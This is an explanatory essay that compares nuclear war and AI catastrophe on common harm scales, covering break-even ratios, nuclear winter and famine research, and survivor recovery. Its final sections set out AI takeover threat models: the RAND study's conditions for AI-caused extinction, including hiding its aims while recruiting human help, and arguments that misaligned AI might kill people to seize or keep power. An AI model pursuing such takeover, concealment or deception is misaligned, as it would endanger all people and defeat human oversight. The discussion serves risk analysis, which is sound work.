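# Counting the harms of nuclear war and catastrophic AI outcomes on a common scale: deaths, suffering and extinction

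## What is being compared, and why does the scale matter?

Nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could each cause a global disaster, and researchers, governments and AI companies now weigh one against the other. A nuclear war might kill hundreds of millions or billions of people but leave survivors, while an AI catastrophe might kill everyone, or leave people alive but no longer in control of their future. Anyone ranking the two needs a common scale, and the ranking depends a good deal on which scale they pick.

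The best-known comparison is a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, announced it in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, wanted countries to put the same level of effort into AI risk as they had put into cooperating to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

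The word "alongside" does not rank the two risks. The sentence also compares an outcome, extinction, with an event, war, that could have many outcomes. The headline of the press release went further and put extinction from AI "on scale with nuclear war". That is an odd claim about death tolls, because a war with any survivors kills fewer people than extinction does. The two can be on one scale only if nuclear war is much more likely or something besides deaths counts.

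Two security experts, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, criticized the analogy between AI and the sudden blast of a nuclear attack in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). *Today's AI Threat*, published by Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), also presents their argument and calls the comparison "misleadingly simple". They trace this all-or-nothing picture to the early Cold War and blame it for some of the worst dynamics of the arms race. They prefer to compare AI with nuclear winter, the global cooling that soot from burning cities would cause, because its damage would spread through global systems in uncertain, complicated ways. They say AI is already causing damage through disinformation, polarization and synthetic media that weaken democratic life.

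This objection is mainly about how the harm would arrive. It doesn't show that AI is the smaller danger, because slow harm can still be enormous. But it does affect the counting, since a tally of immediate deaths would leave out most of the harm from a cascade.

### Catastrophe and extinction

A *global catastrophe* is an event that kills a large share of humanity. Forecasters need a more precise definition. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute described a tournament in which participants forecast catastrophe and extinction separately, with catastrophe defined as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. With 8.3 billion people alive, that means more than 830 million deaths. *Extinction* is the death of all humans, or of so many that the species cannot continue.

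American law has a similar pair of terms, but its lower tier is vaguer. In the legislation's definitions, as reproduced by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), only a potential for human extinction counts as an "existential risk". A "global catastrophic risk" is one that could significantly harm civilization, or set it back, at the global scale, and the definition sets no minimum death toll. Congress asked for an assessment of six such risks, including AI and nuclear war. Under this wording, a permanent worldwide dictatorship that killed nobody would belong in the lower tier, however miserable its subjects, though many philosophers would put it in the upper one.

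### Two outcomes and a break-even ratio

In hypothetical outcome A, a nuclear war kills 400 million of the 8.3 billion people alive. In outcome B, an AI catastrophe kills everyone. Outcome A would be by far the deadliest war in history, but it would kill 4.8% of humanity, which is below the forecasters' threshold for a global catastrophe.

The usual way to compare risks of different sizes is by *expected harm*, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it is on the chosen scale:

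$$\text{expected harm} = p \times h$$

If the scale is deaths, then $h$ is 400 million for A and 8.3 billion for B. The two risks carry equal expected harm when

$$p_A \times 400\text{ million} = p_B \times 8.3\text{ billion}$$

which gives $p_A / p_B = 20.75$, or about 21. This is the *break-even ratio*: how many times likelier the lesser catastrophe must be for the two risks to weigh the same. A 1% risk of B equals a 21% risk of A, because each comes to 83 million expected deaths. (Both probabilities have to cover the same period. A risk per year and a risk per century can't go into one equation.)

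If the chance of B is above 4.8%, B carries more expected deaths than A, even if A is certain. Below 4.8%, which one carries more depends on how likely the war is. The ratio of deaths in B to deaths in A also depends on the size of the war, and is only about 2 for a war that kills 4 billion people.

### How the ratio moves

Nothing so far depends on how people die, how old they are, what happens to the survivors or who would have been born later. The table includes some of these factors. Its assumptions are round numbers chosen to illustrate the arithmetic, not estimates.

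| What counts | Assumption | Outcome A | Outcome B | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | None | 0.4 billion | 8.3 billion | 21 |
| Healthy years lost | Everyone who dies loses 40 years; each survivor of A loses 2 | 31.8 billion | 332 billion | 10 |
| Years of severe suffering | Each survivor of A suffers for a year; everyone in B suffers for a month | 7.9 billion | 0.7 billion | 0.09 |
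| Lives lost or never begun, next 100 years | Without B, the population stays at 8.3 billion and people live 80 years | 0.4 billion | 18.7 billion | 47 |
| Lives lost or never begun, next million years | The same | 0.4 billion | 104 trillion | 260,000 |

If the dead lose 40 years each in both outcomes, counting years of life instead of deaths leaves the ratio at 21. The ratio halves in the table because the total also includes years lost by survivors. A quick extinction has no survivors, but A has 7.9 billion, and a small loss to each adds up to about as many years as all the deaths.

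If suffering is the only unit, Outcome A becomes the greater catastrophe, and B would have to be about eleven times as likely to match it. A count of suffering leaves out whatever is bad about losing a life that would have gone well, so it ranks a fast enough death for everyone as the milder result. Few people would accept that ranking. The figure would change again if the extinction were slow or cruel.

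The last two rows rest on the same moral view, that people who would never be born count as a loss, and differ only in how much of the future they include. That difference alone raises the ratio from 47 to 260,000. At the higher ratio, a 1 in 260,000 chance of B has the same expected loss as A happening for certain.

However, the higher figure depends heavily on the assumption that A does no harm to future generations. If A has a one in a thousand chance of ending civilization for good, with the same loss of future people as in B, the ratio drops from 260,000 to about 1,000. Almost all of A's expected harm over a million years would then come from that small chance rather than from the 400 million deaths.

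Every comparison of this sort therefore involves three choices, often unstated: the unit, whose lives count, and how far ahead to look. A government that counts only its own citizens has made the second choice, which can matter as much as anything in the table. For a country that would lose half its people in A, the ratio is 2. If A would leave the country untouched, there is no ratio, because no chance of A could balance any chance of B.

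### The warnings of September 2026

These choices became part of a public argument in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI firms were "gambling with our lives". *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of more than 150 million views for the post. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Coxon as saying that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", a claim that covers preparing for nuclear war. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

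If Hubinger is right that there is a 10% chance of AI killing all 8.3 billion people, the expected toll is 830 million deaths. That is twice what outcome A would cause if it were certain, so measured by deaths, the AI risk is larger however likely A is. A war that killed 4 billion people would need a probability of about 21% to match it.

Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and a long-standing sceptic, took the other side; Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports his view that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This compares only probabilities. If the nuclear holocaust killed as many people as outcome A, AI extinction could be twenty times less likely and still carry slightly more expected deaths. LeCun presumably means a larger war, and the larger the war, the more his remark counts against putting AI first.

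Some of the disagreement is about what the warnings refer to. As Scribner notes, some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, shows how easily these meanings are conflated. The headline is about extinction, but one of the pioneers, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". People could survive that, and if nobody died, it would score zero on a scale of deaths, though Christiano surely meant to warn of a serious harm.

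The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the systems at issue are agents, programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and then carry it out. Newport does not believe that such agents can become superintelligent by themselves and threaten humanity's existence, but is still alarmed and expects agents with hacking tools and no supervision to do a great deal of damage. That position can't be expressed on a scale that runs from safety to extinction.

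### What is "similarly bad" to extinction?

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, warned of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) found the phrase grimly funny and asked what is similarly bad to human extinction.

Benthall uses a formula from risk analysis, $R = H \times E \times V$, where $H$ is the probability of a hazard, $E$ is the value of what is exposed to it, and $V$ is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. This is expected harm, with the badness split into how much there is to lose and how much of it the hazard would destroy. For extinction, the widest exposure Benthall considers is all the human life that would otherwise have been lived until the sun burns out. That choice settles whose lives count and how far ahead to look, and it puts extinction near the bottom row of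 the table. Hinton argued that AI might dominate humanity the way humans dominate chickens. Benthall points out that this is a different exposure. People stand to lose control in that case, and perhaps also their lives.

The formula also exposes a classification problem. Benthall argues that if an AI system designs a virus or sets off nuclear weapons, the direct hazard is the virus or the weapons. A nuclear war that an AI system started could be classed as either a nuclear risk or an AI risk, and anyone who listed it as both would count the same deaths twice.

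The philosopher Hilary Greaves had already given a conditional answer to the question about "similarly bad" in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). She argues that extinction is a poor definition of the worst case. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only *premature* extinction can be the catastrophe. The species itself is also not what matters from an impartial point of view. If humans evolved into something else, or if AI systems with minds and good lives of their own took over, much of the value might survive. On that view, whether outcome B is the worst case depends on what came after it.

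Greaves describes two disasters that leave people alive. In one, a totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in misery. In the other, the climate changes so severely that the Earth can only ever support far fewer people. To include such cases, Greaves defines an *existential catastrophe* as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, whether or not anyone dies. The more common definition is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been.

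The benchmark works only for people who think premature extinction is enormously bad, a view Greaves calls controversial. That view follows easily if the goodness of an outcome is the sum of all the wellbeing in it. It is much less clear for people who think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, or who care far more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness. They might still dread the totalitarian regime, and might think it worse than extinction. The meaning of "similarly bad" therefore depends on which scale the speaker uses.

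Permanence is also much harder to check than deaths. Someone who lived through the first year of such a regime could not know whether it would last, or therefore whether an existential catastrophe had happened. Jhrosenberg, in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, recalls that the Forecasting Research Institute wanted a broad definition for its questions but struggled to find satisfactory tests for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the loss of humanity's long-term potential.

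Greaves's list also includes an all-out nuclear war whose survivors fall back to subsistence and never rebuild an advanced civilization. Outcome A leaves 7.9 billion people alive. Depending on what happens to them, it could be one twenty-first as bad as extinction or almost equally bad.

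## How many people would a nuclear war kill, and would the survivors recover?

The 400 million deaths in outcome A were an assumption, and published estimates for a nuclear war run far above and below that number. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the notice for an October lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, gives a range from no deaths to everyone on Earth. Toon, who helped develop the theory of nuclear winter in the 1980s, says explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, and fallout about a tenth as many. Environmental change and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many as the explosions. Scientists can calculate deaths from blast and burns fairly easily, but deaths from environmental change, which could be most of the total, are much harder to predict.

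### Blast, fire and radiation

A nuclear explosion releases its energy as heat, a shock wave and radiation. The heat can burn people and start fires kilometres away, and the shock wave knocks down buildings and starts more fires. An explosion near the ground also throws up debris, which comes down within about a day as highly radioactive fallout. This account comes from the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a scientific review that the US Congress ordered.

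Lili Xia and colleagues published the best-known casualty figures in Nature Food in 2022. In their smallest scenario, India and Pakistan use 100 bombs of about Hiroshima's size (15 kilotons) on cities, and the explosions kill 27 million people. In their largest, 4,400 bombs of 100 kilotons hit France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia and China, and the explosions kill 360 million. That is about 270,000 deaths per bomb in the small war and 82,000 in the large one, although the bombs in the large war are almost seven times as powerful. Presumably the first bombs hit the most crowded places, and later ones hit places with fewer people.

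Both scenarios assume every bomb hits an urban target, which probably wouldn't happen in a real war. The National Academies want future studies to use a realistic mix of urban and other targets, and they expect a country at war to use around half of its arsenal. Their large scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia's. They add that the true number could be much lower or higher, depending on what each side decides.

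### Soot, cooling and famine

Burning cities produce soot, and how long it stays in the air depends on how high it rises. Rain removes most particles from the lower atmosphere within about a week, but particles in the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. Soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, so a cloud that gets high enough keeps rising on its own. Less sunlight then reaches the ground, so the ground cools.

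Xia and colleagues simulated the climate with between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, then used the resulting weather to model fisheries and crops of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. From these results, they estimated how many calories each country would have in the second year, once people had eaten the stored food.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Bombs | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Share of 2010 population | Break-even ratio |
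|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kt | 27 million | 255 million | 4% | 26 |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kt | 52 million | 926 million | 14% | 7.2 |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kt | 97 million | 1.43 billion | 21% | 4.7 |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kt | 127 million | 2.08 billion | 31% | 3.2 |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kt | 164 million | 2.51 billion | 37% | 2.7 |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kt | 360 million | 5.34 billion | 80% | 1.3 |

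All but the last of these are wars between India and Pakistan. The break-even ratio with extinction is 6.7 billion, the 2010 population of the countries in the study, divided by the number of people without food, on the assumption that they all die. (Adding direct deaths would count some people twice, because the model tries to feed the whole 2010 population, including people the bombs have already killed.)

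In the smallest scenario, cropland cools by up to 1.5°C and world crop production falls by 7% over the first five years. In the largest, cropland cools by up to 14.8°C and production falls by about 90% in the third and fourth years. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5°C colder than now in the last ice age. Losses also vary by country. After 150 million tonnes of soot, Russia, China and the United States each lose about 99% of their food calories, while India loses 65%.

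These figures depend on three assumptions: all international food trade stops, people eat half the grain now fed to livestock, and each country rations food so that as many people as possible get 1,911 kilocalories a day and everyone else gets nothing. If households also stopped wasting food, the largest figure would fall only slightly, to 5.08 billion.

The famine in the first row of the table, which covers the smallest war, results mainly from the model's assumption that no food crosses a border. With half the animal feed going to people, the world would have 13.5% more food calories than in 2010, yet 255 million people in countries that import food would have nothing to eat. Even without a war, ending all trade in 2010 would have left about 5% of people, or roughly 350 million, without enough food.

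Sharing food could also prevent famine after much larger regional wars. If people ate all the crops they now feed to animals, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even if a war put 47 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. But with 150 million tonnes, the world's food supply would fall by 77%. An equal share would then be about 650 kilocalories a day, too little for anyone to live on.

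The study leaves out other factors that could raise or lower the toll. Farmers in the model don't switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, and nobody turns to foods that need little sunlight. The model also omits shortages of fuel and fertilizer, radioactive contamination, and the extra ultraviolet light that a damaged ozone layer would let through. No government could ration food as well as the model assumes, so on that point the estimated toll is too low.

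The scenarios also need some caution, because the war with 500 bombs uses more than India and Pakistan have. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put their combined stockpile at about 350 warheads in early 2025. The scenario with 250 bombs of 15 kilotons uses fewer than that and leaves 14% of humanity without food. If those people died within five years, the war would pass the forecasters' threshold for a global catastrophe.

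### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

Xia and colleagues took their soot figures from earlier studies, and other scientists dispute those figures. The estimate is a chain of multiplications:

$$S = A \times F \times b \times e \times (1 - r)$$

$S$ is the soot that rises high enough to affect the climate, $A$ is the area that burns, $F$ is the fuel per square metre, $b$ is the fraction of the fuel that burns, $e$ is the share of burnt fuel that becomes soot, and $r$ is the share of soot that rain removes as it rises.

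Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, gives the values behind the 5-million-tonne scenario. Each bomb burns 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, and rain removes 20% of the soot. The fires from 100 bombs would therefore have to produce 6.25 million tonnes of soot, or 4.8 kilograms for every square metre burnt. Hamburg, where wartime bombing started a firestorm, had between 120 and 470 kilograms of wood per square metre, so a similar city would need to turn only 1% to 4% of its fuel into soot. A city with 40 kilograms per square metre, the minimum for a firestorm, would need to turn 12% into soot. Assuming a city with little to burn gives a much smaller $S$.

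Toon and the climatologist Alan Robock helped revive nuclear winter research this century. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), by Robock and colleagues, found that 100 Hiroshima-size bombs would cause years of cooling and reduced rainfall, even though they hold less than 0.03% of the explosive power in the world's arsenals. The researchers attributed this to the large amount of fuel in modern cities and to strong subtropical sunlight, which heats the smoke and lifts it high into the stratosphere.

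Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, simulated the same war in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018) and reached a different conclusion. In their simulations, the fires made about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but most of it never rose above about 12 kilometres, and rain soon washed it out. None produced a nuclear winter, and the effects on global surface temperature were small and lasted at most five years.

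The two groups largely agree about what soot does once it is high up. They used the same climate model, and when Reisner and colleagues placed 5 million tonnes of soot between 9 and 13 kilometres, they got results similar to the earlier ones. The amounts of soot are also fairly close, partly by accident. Hess explains that the Los Alamos team assumed a target with little fuel, which lowers the soot estimate, but also assumed that all the carbon in the burning fuel became soot, which raises it. The groups differ mainly on how high the soot rises. In the Los Alamos simulation, most of the soot stayed below 9 kilometres, where rain removed 78% of it within two months. In the other group's 2014 study, 60% to 70% of the soot reached the stratosphere within a couple of weeks.

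Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team hadn't simulated a firestorm. The team was reluctant to choose a foreign city as a target, so it used a generic suburb of Atlanta. Robock calculated that the area around the target held only 1.4 kilograms of fuel per square metre, less than the weight of soot that the 5-million-tonne estimate requires. The simulated air was also dry, so no water vapour condensed in the plume to release heat and lift it further. The simulated fire lasted 40 minutes, while the wartime firestorms lasted hours.

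The Los Alamos team expected a weaker fire because images of Indian and Pakistani cities suggested that they are mainly concrete. When a concrete building collapses, the rubble starves the fire of oxygen, which would leave a smouldering centre inside a ring of flames. The team answered the criticism about fuel with two more simulations, one with the minimum fuel load for a firestorm and one with 18 times as much. They also accused Robock's group of making overly pessimistic assumptions.

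Other evidence supports Robock's account of how the plume rises. The National Academies review cites simulations in which moisture raises a smoke plume by several kilometres, and estimates that the smoke over Hamburg reached 9 to 12 kilometres. Smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019–2020 rose from 14 to 30 kilometres over about two months by absorbing sunlight. But those fires put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, 250 times less than the smallest war scenario. Nagasaki, unlike Hiroshima, had no firestorm. Its fire covered about a quarter of the area of Hiroshima's, perhaps because there was less fuel and hills shielded part of the city.

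A third team, Wagman and colleagues, simulated the same war with a separate model for each plume in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). Weak fires with plumes between 2 and 4 kilometres high had negligible effects on the climate, and the effects grew as more intense fires carried more smoke into the upper atmosphere. The dispute seems to be about how well a modern city would burn after a nuclear explosion, and nobody has good data on that.

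Some people explain the disagreement by who employs the scientists. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) points out that university scientists and civilian agencies have mostly found severe cooling, while doubts have come from the weapons laboratories, which benefit from a more aggressive nuclear posture. In *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (2026), Florian Jehn, who studies global food catastrophes, complains that outsiders can't easily get the Los Alamos data and code. But he also says that a small number of researchers produce most nuclear winter studies, many of them from the same underlying data. These are good reasons to want replication, but they aren't evidence about physical questions such as how well concrete burns.

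The Los Alamos result also covers only a war with 100 small bombs in South Asia, though people sometimes apply it more broadly. A war with thousands of 100-kiloton weapons would start bigger fires, and bigger or hotter fires send smoke higher. Someone who accepts the whole study could therefore still expect a nuclear winter after a war between the United States and Russia.

A National Academies committee concluded that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about how countries would use the weapons, how the fires would behave and how ecosystems and societies would respond. Uncertainty at each step carries over to the next, so the committee asked US agencies to organize comparisons in which several models run the same scenarios, as climate scientists already do for global warming. The committee ran no models itself and gave no death toll, and its remit excluded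 fallout. Ross notes that it largely avoided saying which studies were more credible.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly created a panel of 21 experts to study the physical and social effects of a nuclear war over days, weeks and decades. The previous UN study of this kind dates from 1988. The panel was still taking evidence in 2026 and has not yet published any findings. Its report is due in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Jehn's paper began as a submission to the panel.

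### Trade, power and medicine

A nuclear war would also kill people by stopping the systems that keep them alive. In *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in October 2026, the political scientist Nick Ritchie argues that food, water, energy, trade and finance are now so closely linked that even a limited war could cause failures far from any explosion. These systems are designed for efficiency and have little spare capacity.

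The failures would add up, for example in farming. Countries under attack would lose much of their industry, including factories that make fertilizer and pesticides. Research that Jehn cites finds that losing such supplies could cut harvests by up to 70%, and part of that loss would add to the losses from cold. World food stocks would last about nine months. Sea ice could close several important ports, and deeper frost could break water pipes across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Long blackouts are also likely. A study of New Zealand found that even a country that escaped the war entirely could run out of imported medicines.

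The National Academies expect further deaths from disease, malnutrition and the lack of emergency care, as well as large movements of refugees, but they don't estimate the numbers. Xia and colleagues count only the direct deaths and the people without food, so their figures would be too low if everything else in the study were right.

But more trade and faster adaptation would lower the death toll, perhaps by a lot. Jehn cites a 2024 study by Morgan Rivers and colleagues, who concluded that many, and potentially all, of the famine deaths could be prevented if countries kept trading and quickly changed what they grow and eat. The new foods would include seaweed, crops moved to warmer regions and protein made by microbes in tanks. Jehn is probably somewhat optimistic, since he wrote his paper with help from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes such foods. He admits that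 research on how trade could continue after a nuclear war has barely begun. It may not continue, since governments banned exports during the rice crisis of 2007–2008, a far smaller shock.

These studies' estimates of famine deaths from a full war between the United States and Russia range from close to zero to more than 5 billion. Extinction would kill all 8.3 billion people now alive. That is 23 times as many as would die if the explosions killed 360 million people and there were no famine, a case close to outcome A. If 80% of humanity starved, extinction would kill only 1.25 times as many. So the break-even ratio for the same war, with the same number of bombs, could be almost anything from 1 to 23, depending mostly on the soot and on what the survivors do about food.

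### Why most analysts expect survivors

Even in the worst case in Xia's table, about 1.4 billion people still have food. Many of them live in countries near the equator or in the Southern Hemisphere, where the cooling is milder and there are few likely targets. Australia does particularly well because it grows a lot of wheat, and the model's wheat yields there fall only slightly or even rise. New Zealand is also better placed than most countries, and refugees would probably head for both.

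These two countries together have about 33 million inhabitants. If only they survived, 99.6% of humanity would be dead, but the species would not be extinct. To kill everyone, a war would have to destroy every such refuge, though neither bombs nor local fallout would reach most of them. The soot would also have to stay in the atmosphere until every source of food ran out, but in the simulations the climate largely recovers after about a decade.

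*Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes of extinction, judges nuclear war unlikely to wipe out humanity directly. It counts about 12,500 warheads worldwide, down from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s. Smaller arsenals make the worst case less bad than it used to be, though the world's population has roughly doubled since 1980 and more people now live in cities.

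There is some reason to think a nuclear war could cause human extinction. Toon compares nuclear winter with the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, which darkened the sky and killed about 75% of known species. The asteroid's effects were physically similar but more extreme, and many animals survived them without stored food or technology. The comparison therefore shows how destructive darkness can be, but it doesn't make human extinction look likely. The National Academies also mention that extra snow and ice could reflect enough sunlight to bring on long-lasting ice age conditions, and a war might involve engineered diseases. These possibilities are hard to rule out, which is why forecasters give nuclear extinction a small probability instead of zero.

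### Would the survivors rebuild?

Luisa Rodriguez, who had earlier studied nuclear winter at the think tank Rethink Priorities, asked in a 2020 essay whether the collapse of civilization would lead directly to extinction. She considered one catastrophe that killed half of humanity and left buildings and the climate intact, another that killed 90% and brought severe cooling, and a third that killed 99.99% and left about 800,000 survivors. She thought extinction within a generation was unlikely in all three cases.

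She argues that a small number of survivors would inherit the stores and tools of a much larger population, which would give them time to learn to farm. She also argues that survivors would be scattered across the world in separate groups, and the species would continue if any one group did. If 100 isolated groups each had a 90% chance of dying out, and their fates were independent, the chance of losing all of them would be $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because a nuclear winter would hit all the groups at once. If they all failed for the same reason, having 100 of them would help very little.

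A group also needs enough people to avoid inbreeding and survive bad luck. In 1980, Ian Franklin proposed the conservation biology rule of thumb that a population needs at least 50 breeding individuals in the short run and 500 in the long run. Lochran Traill and colleagues pooled estimates of this minimum for many species in 2007 and got a median of about 4,200. The anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended a much more cautious 14,000 to 44,000 people for a voyage to another star, where no help could come. Even 44,000 is 1 in 190,000 of the people alive today, and Australia and New Zealand together have 750 times that many.

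In her essay, Rodriguez deliberately left open whether the survivors would rebuild an advanced civilization. The philosopher William MacAskill, who drew on her research for *What We Owe the Future* (2022), thinks they probably would. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, and survivors would already have domesticated crops, as well as books, scrap metal and machines to copy. Hiroshima regained its pre-war population within little more than a decade, but it had help from the rest of Japan, and after a global war there might be nobody to send help.

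It is less certain that survivors would rebuild industry, because the industrial revolution happened only once before it spread. It also ran on coal, and people have already burnt much of the coal that is easy to reach. MacAskill regards this as a serious obstacle to recovery. Charcoal and water power could replace some of the coal, but industry would probably grow more slowly and at greater cost. A delay of several centuries would be terrible for those who lived through it, but would make little difference over millions of years unless something else went wrong in the meantime.

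Other arguments concern what kind of society survivors would rebuild. Nick Beckstead argued in a 2015 essay, *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, that a disaster could do lasting harm without killing everyone, by disrupting a period of unusually good progress. Democracy, science and some international cooperation depend on institutions that took a long time to build, and a society emerging from famine and war might be more violent and authoritarian. If it later developed powerful technology, it could make those traits permanent. But people who had lived through a nuclear war might instead decide to get rid of nuclear weapons. History gives very little evidence either way, since no collapse has ever been global.

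The planet itself might not return to its old state. Jehn cites one study suggesting a mass extinction of other species and another in which the oceans settle into a new state that could last. But most nuclear winter simulations end 15 to 20 years after the war because the models take a lot of computing power. They therefore can't show whether the damage would be permanent.

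## What would an AI catastrophe do to people?

Estimates of nuclear deaths differ by billions, but they all begin with bombs hitting targets. The events called "AI catastrophe" have much less in common. A terrorist might use AI to design a virus. AI systems might seize power and kill some or all people. Humans might gradually hand over the economy and the government to machines without any violent deaths. A few people might use AI to rule everyone else permanently. The possible death toll ranges from zero to 8.3 billion, and disagreement about how likely each event is adds further uncertainty.

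### Engineered pandemics

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) divides the fears into people using powerful AI as a weapon and humans losing control of AI systems. The standard example of misuse is a biological weapon, because AI could help people without the necessary skill design one.

In 2024 Jason Matheny, chief executive of the think tank RAND, and two co-authors contrasted the coronavirus with a pathogen designed by someone who wanted to kill. In the worst case, they wrote, "the worldwide death toll might exceed that of the Black Death" (quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *The threat of biological conflict is rising. Are we prepared?*, 2024). The comparison could refer to the number of deaths or to the share of the population killed. The Black Death killed tens of millions of people, fewer than the 400 million in outcome A. But it also killed about one in three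 Europeans, and a third of the people alive today would be 2.8 billion, about seven times as many as in outcome A.

### Could AI kill everyone with known weapons?

A pandemic that killed a third of humanity would still leave 5.5 billion people. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to study whether AI could kill everyone, and he describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and looked for a counterexample. They ignored whether AI would try to cause extinction and asked only whether an attempt could succeed.

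Nuclear weapons seem too weak to kill everyone. The team expected some people to survive even if an AI system launched every warhead in the world, for much the same reasons as researchers who study ordinary nuclear wars. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

Pathogens are more worrying. Even one that killed 99.99% of people would leave far more than the few thousand survivors the team thinks could eventually revive the species. But several pathogens together could probably kill almost everyone they reached, and AI could help spread them around the world quickly. Communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening would be harder to kill, because something would have to find them first.

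Ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction either, since people could move towards the poles. But factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would make all of Earth uninhabitable.

Vermeer's team concluded that any such plan would fail unless the AI system had extinction as a goal, controlled physical systems such as chemical plants, and persuaded people to help it while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep running after the people who maintain its power supply and data centres had died.

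The full report is less reassuring than Vermeer's summary that it would be "very hard" for AI to kill everyone. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusions. The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They couldn't tell whether extinction by pathogens was likely, and didn't rule it out. They called heat-trapping gases a true extinction threat, but weren't sure what AI would add. They added that an attacker could combine methods, for instance by firing nuclear weapons at places a pandemic had missed, and that the few survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

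Critics mainly object to the study's question. Conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. AI systems that took control in a similar way could kill the remaining people later, by any method and without hurrying. They would no longer need to hide, and by then robots might be maintaining the power stations, so two of the four requirements would matter much less. The study also considers only three threats that people already understand. A system cleverer than its designers might find others, an objection that is hard to answer but also impossible to test.

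The RAND work is decent evidence that a sudden attack on today's world would leave survivors, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if AI systems already ran everything. The researchers also say that extinction isn't plausible in their three scenarios unless somebody intends it, whereas the best-known argument that AI would kill everyone involves no such intention.

### Would a takeover kill everyone?

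The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that humans consist of useful resources and depend on many more, so humanity could quickly become extinct. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, once wrote that a machine might wipe people out while pursuing an unrelated goal, because the resources humans live on could serve most goals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes both. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares this kind of extinction to the daily killing of insects on motorways, which drivers don't intend.

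Public arguments about AI risk often go straight from a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want, to human extinction. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down what speakers say about AI risk into chains of reasoning, and 14 of these chains, from 12 speakers, end with such a system eliminating humanity. One step in the argument is that most possible goals have no place for humans. But even a system with no particular use for people might leave them alive if doing so took almost none of its resources.

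Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, examined this possibility in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). A takeover here means that misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, rather than gaining it through deals with humans that the AIs mostly honour. Greenblatt thinks people might then die for three main reasons.

AI systems might kill people to take power or to keep it. The death toll could be anywhere from almost nobody to most of humanity. Weaker systems might kill more people, because human resistance would be a greater threat to them. Several rogue systems might try to take power and fail before one succeeded, and a failed attempt could involve something like a deliberate pandemic. But a system that still needed human allies might have good reason to limit the killing.

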